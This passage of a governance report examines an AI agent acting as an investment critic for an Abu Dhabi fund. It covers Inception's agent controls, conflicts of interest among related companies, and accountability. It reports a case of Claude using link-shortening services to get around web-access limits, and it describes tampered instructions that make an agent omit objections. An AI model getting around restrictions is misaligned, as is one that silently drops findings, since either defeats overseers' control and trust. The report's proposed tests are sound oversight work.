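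Later statements emphasise people more. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reports that part of the project will follow the principle "human leads, AI enables", with a system for classifying tasks. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) says officials remain responsible for priorities and consequential judgements. The two aims are compatible if the government lets agents complete routine work and keeps important decisions for officials. But a target of half of all operations doesn't distinguish between the two, and a minister with a deadline has a reason to classify a doubtful task as routine.

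The target covers the federal government, and an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund belongs to the emirate, so the target probably doesn't bind the fund. It could still affect the fund indirectly, because senior people in Abu Dhabi's institutions know what their government wants. A fund may also find it easier to announce an AI critic than to admit after a year that the critic wasn't useful.

### The controls on InceptionClaw

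InceptionClaw, Inception's assistant for executives and officials, is the best public example of how the company restricts an agent. Nothing connects it to the Abu Dhabi fund, but a fund buying any agent from Inception could ask for the same protections. Inception lists eight protections but does not explain most of them, so some of the meanings given here are inferred from how the terms are usually used.

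Four of the controls limit what the assistant can reach. "Agent-as-employee isolation" presumably gives each assistant its own account and permissions, like a member of staff. A "managed secrets vault" stores passwords, and "zero-trust network access" checks every connection, including those from inside the network. "Infrastructure isolation" keeps the assistant's computing separate from other systems.

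Two more controls cover the assistant's skills, which are small programs for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending an email. Users choose them from a curated marketplace, and a tiered risk model sorts the skills by how much harm they could do. According to G42's *Inception launches InceptionClaw, a sovereign AI super assistant*, each skill goes through a code review and receives a cryptographic signature, so the system can detect later changes.

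The remaining controls are an approval inbox and a defence against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a document or message. The assistant's requests to take high-stakes actions wait in the inbox until a person approves them. G42 also promises spending limits and a tamper-proof audit trail of every action. The spending limits are meant to prevent "runaway costs", so they may cap the cost of running the assistant rather than the value of what it can buy.

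A fund could use the risk tiers to sort a challenger agent's actions. Reading the proposal would be in the lowest tier, and posting objections to the committee's folder in the next. Emailing the deal team might be higher, since a mistaken email could reveal one team's documents to another. Contacting the target company or delaying a vote would always need approval. Inception hasn't published where its own tiers begin and end, or who may move a skill from one to another.

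The approval inbox works only if the person reading it has time to think. Someone who spends a minute on each of 200 daily requests will spend more than three hours on approvals, and will probably stop reading carefully well before the end. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which published a governance framework for AI agents, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. A committee that worries about automation bias should therefore send people fewer, more serious requests and let the system handle harmless ones.

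Any set of controls may fail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around restrictions, for example by using link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access tool. These cases had minimal real-world impact.

These controls mostly restrict actions, such as spending money or sending a message, but an agent can also do harm by leaving something out. This gap matters more for a challenger agent than for an executive's assistant. If someone edits the challenger's instructions so that it no longer mentions a target's debts to a sister company, it reads the same files and produces a shorter report without taking any high-stakes action. The audit trail might reveal the change, but only if it covers the instructions as well as the agent's actions and somebody independent reads it.

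### When a deal involves a related company

The people and companies around Abu Dhabi's funds and G42 overlap a great deal. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs ADIA. *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*, G42's 2024 announcement with Microsoft, carried by wallstreet-online, also named him as G42's chairman. Mubadala is an investor in G42. According to Semafor, executives from both Mubadala and G42 sit on the board of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, and the fund's principals are Sheikh Tahnoon and Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak.

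Mubadala has also become part of Inception's sales operation. In May 2026, Solutions+ (2026), a Mubadala company that provides consulting and shared services, announced that it would lead the delivery of Inception's products across the Mubadala group, act as the main client contact and provide project governance. Inception will continue to develop the products. A week earlier, Core42 (2026) announced an agreement with Solutions+ to supply cloud and AI infrastructure to the group.

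If Mubadala is the fund in the Sharjah disclosure, its subsidiary Solutions+ may have helped install the agent, and a G42 company may host the data. Solutions+'s involvement would reduce G42's control over the agent but wouldn't make the agent independent of Mubadala's management. Solutions+ also has a commercial reason to report that Inception's products work well. The announcement concerns business software in general and doesn't mention investment decisions.

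None of these connections shows that anyone has interfered with an objection. Most of the fund's deals probably have nothing to do with G42, and on those the supplier has no obvious reason to want a particular answer. The difficulty arises when the fund's owners, directors or supplier have an interest in the target company.

AppliedAI makes software for automating work in regulated industries. It is a partner of Inception, and its investors include both Mubadala and G42, according to Zawya. If an Abu Dhabi fund considered putting another $100 million into AppliedAI and asked an Inception agent to argue against it, a good objection might be that AppliedAI depends on related companies for its sales. The agent's supplier, the supplier's parent and possibly the fund itself would not welcome that objection.

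Several groups could affect whether the committee sees the agent's objections. The developer of the language model decides how the model generally behaves. Inception writes the product's basic instructions, and whoever installs the product adds others for the customer. The fund's administrators can choose which documents the agent may search. An operator with access to the system's storage might also be able to read the objections before the committee does, or replace them. Inception advertises a unified "fleet command center" for agents across G42's affiliates, so a fund should ask whether its agent would appear on any screen outside the fund.

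The interference could be unintentional. After a complaint about an unfair objection, an engineer might add a responsible-sounding instruction to avoid negative statements about partner companies unless a public source supports them. Because the best evidence in a deal often comes from private documents, the agent would become less critical of these companies.

A fund can test for this by giving the agent two versions of the proposal, one with the real names of the company and its owners and one with invented names. The agent runs several times on each version because a model's output varies. If the objection about related sales keeps appearing with the invented names but not with the real ones, someone should examine the agent's instructions. A model may recognise a famous company even with the names changed, so the test will work better on smaller companies.

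The fund's internal auditors could also keep a copy of the approved instructions and compare it with the version the agent used on each deal. Software can do this by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone edits the text. The auditors should receive the agent's first objections at the same time as the committee, because a record that only the supplier or the deal team can see gives little protection against either of them.

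For deals with a related company, the fund could add a second agent from an outside supplier. That supplier may not be fully independent, because MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Semafor reported. But a stake in a model developer gives an investor much less power than control would, and doesn't normally include access to customers' documents. The fund could also run an open model on its own computers, with instructions written by its auditors. This agent might find fewer problems than a stronger commercial model, but it would only need to find the ones the main agent had left out.

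### The case for a local supplier

An Abu Dhabi fund still has good reasons to buy from Inception. The company promises to process data inside the UAE and can send engineers to the fund's offices, and either side can take a dispute to local courts.

Shared ownership also has some advantages. A supplier from the same emirate has little to gain by revealing the fund's maximum bid to a foreign rival, and its owners would share the loss if it did. A foreign consultant or software company may serve several bidders for the same target. G42's conflicts are also fairly easy to identify in advance, because the fund can keep a list of companies connected with G42, which it can't easily do for the clients of a large foreign company.

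Inception is a local supplier, but not all of its technology is local. InceptionClaw, for example, runs on OpenAI's models. A fund that chose Inception to avoid depending on American technology would want to know whether the agent could keep working if its model became unavailable. The fund would also have to repeat its tests after switching models, because the agent might find different objections.

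On balance, using a local supplier for most deals and a separate check for related ones seems better than excluding the local supplier. The fund would keep its most sensitive documents with a local supplier and pay for extra independence where it needs it most. This works only if fund staff outside the deal team decide which deals count as related. The check would lose its independence if Inception, or a deal team that wants approval, made that decision.

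### Responsibility for a bad decision

*The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the UAE Government, includes human oversight, governance and accountability among its principles. It describes human judgement as irreplaceable and treats oversight as a way to correct errors and bias. These principles support keeping a person in charge of an investment decision, but they do not establish who would be liable if the decision went wrong.

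The federal plan for agents is somewhat more specific about organisations. According to Dubai Media Office, the Cabinet's governance framework sets out the roles and responsibilities of ministries and federal bodies in the project, a group that does not include an emirate's sovereign wealth fund. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* reports experts' warnings that governance in the UAE has to move from policy documents to working controls. In Singapore, IMDA's framework clearly states that humans must remain accountable for agents, but this too is guidance about who should answer and does not provide a way to divide a loss.

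The Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary governance principles that a group of sovereign wealth funds agreed to in 2008, call for a clear division of roles within a fund and a defined system of accountability. They also call for funds to deal with third parties on economic and financial grounds and under clear rules, which is relevant when a fund buys software from a related company. The principles predate AI agents by many years, so a fund that followed them would still have to decide for itself where an agent fits into its division of roles.

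The law under which the fund operates, its internal rules and its contract with Inception would determine what the agent may do and who is legally responsible for it. Nobody has named the fund, so its founding law can't be identified, and the contract is not public. Software suppliers often limit the damages they will pay, so the fund would probably bear most of the loss from a bad investment even if a faulty objection from the agent contributed to it.

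The fund can reduce the uncertainty by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. Suppose the agent misreads a table, treating multiples of revenue as multiples of earnings, and the committee rejects a good company that a rival then buys, doubling its money. The committee should answer for rejecting the deal without checking the table. If the fund had never tested the agent on such tables, the executive who approved its use should answer for that. Inception should answer if the agent fell short of an accuracy standard in the contract, which is another reason to agree on the standard in advance.

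The division of responsibility becomes less clear as the agent gains authority. If the agent delays a vote and the seller withdraws, the committee never made a decision, so responsibility has to fall on whoever gave the agent that power and on the chair, who could have ended the delay. If the agent casts the deciding vote, people who voted the other way can reasonably deny responsibility, and the agent can't accept it. A fund that wants to give an agent a vote should therefore name a person who can overrule it and who answers for the vote if they don't.
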